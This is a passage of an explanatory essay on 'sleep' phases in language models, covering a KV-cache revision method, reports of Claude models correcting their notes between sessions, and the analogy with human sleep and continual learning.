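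The follow-up paper, by Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, appeared in November. It applies the idea to ordinary transformers and ordinary text, and drops the clearing of the context. After every 256 tokens the model pauses, goes over them again, and revises their keys and values in the KV cache. During the pause each token can also draw on later tokens in the same stretch, which is impossible while the model is writing. A gate decides how much of the old entry to keep:

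*K* ← (1 − *α*) · *K*(new) + *α* · *K*

If the old number is 2, the new one is 4 and *α* is 0.75, the cache stores 2.5. Without the gate, predictions got noticeably worse right after each pause, probably because useful old entries had disappeared.

This makes in-context learning more efficient. On computer code written after the training data, a model with 1.2 billion weights and one extra pass predicted as well as the ordinary model with 2.1 times as much context, or 2.39 times as much when the number of extra passes was three. The benefit grew as the context got longer, but in the first 256 tokens, before any sleep, these models did slightly worse than the ordinary one. They also learned new labels, such as "foo" for a negative film review and "bar" for a positive one, more readily from examples.

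Writing takes only 3% to 8% longer, because the pauses are rare and the model processes a whole stretch of text at once. But training and reading a long prompt before answering each take about two or four times as much computation. Lee and colleagues gave all the models the same amount of text but not the same amount of computation, so an ordinary model given comparable computation might close some of the gap. They suggest that a model could sleep while it waits for a user to reply.

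### What is left in the morning

Anthropic uses the same vocabulary for a system that doesn't change the weights. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that Claude models "dream" between sessions by rereading and correcting their notes. While playing Pokémon Red, Claude had noted that a building at the western entrance to a mountain was on the eastern side. Each time it left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed the mountain, and it fell off the same ledge three times. During a dreaming session, it compared its notes with the full record of play and corrected the entry, and it then got through. In another experiment, according to РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина*, Claude spent 128 idle periods turning 350,000 company documents into a linked reference work. Its accuracy on 25 hard questions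 rose from 13% to 48%, though the sessions took a lot of computation.

The word sleep therefore covers changes that last for very different lengths of time:

| System | What changes during sleep | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| *Language Models Need Sleep* | newly activated weights | kept for later use |
| *SHARP* | weights of the upper memory layers | kept for later use |
| *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* | fast weights | until the current text ends |
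| *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* | the KV cache | until the context goes |
| Anthropic's dreaming | written notes | until someone edits them |

Neither of Lee's papers tests carrying the fast weights or the cache over to a new session, so both methods, as tested, would lose a correction once the session ended. Of the three sleep papers, only *Language Models Need Sleep* changes a language model's lasting weights, and the reading test confirms that the model retains something from a passage after the passage is removed.

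### How far the human case goes

People alternate between gathering experience while awake and consolidating it during sleep, and they are generally intelligent. So a system can be generally intelligent even if it has separate phases with different kinds of learning, rather than one uniform learning process that runs all the time.

This doesn't mean that general intelligence depends on the nightly phase from day to day. In January 1964 Randy Gardner, a 17-year-old from San Diego, finished eleven days without sleep. His memory and concentration had suffered, but he could still answer questions at a press conference. Like H.M., he could draw on what he had consolidated over many years.

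Human sleep and waking offer weaker support for freezing a model for a year, because people learn in both phases and switch between them every day. A frozen model with no notes and no context from earlier sessions does neither. Sutton could fairly point out that synapses also change while a person is awake. A defender of current models could answer that learning from context serves the same purpose, much as Wang and her colleagues think activity in the prefrontal cortex does. If learning is defined by behaviour, that answer accounts for learning while awake, but the model still needs a counterpart to learning during sleep.

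Cursor Tab already updates more often than people sleep, but each update consolidates the experience of thousands of programmers. An assistant would match the human pattern much better if it learned from its context during the day and trained a personal adapter on that day's work at night. The nightly training could use gradient descent.
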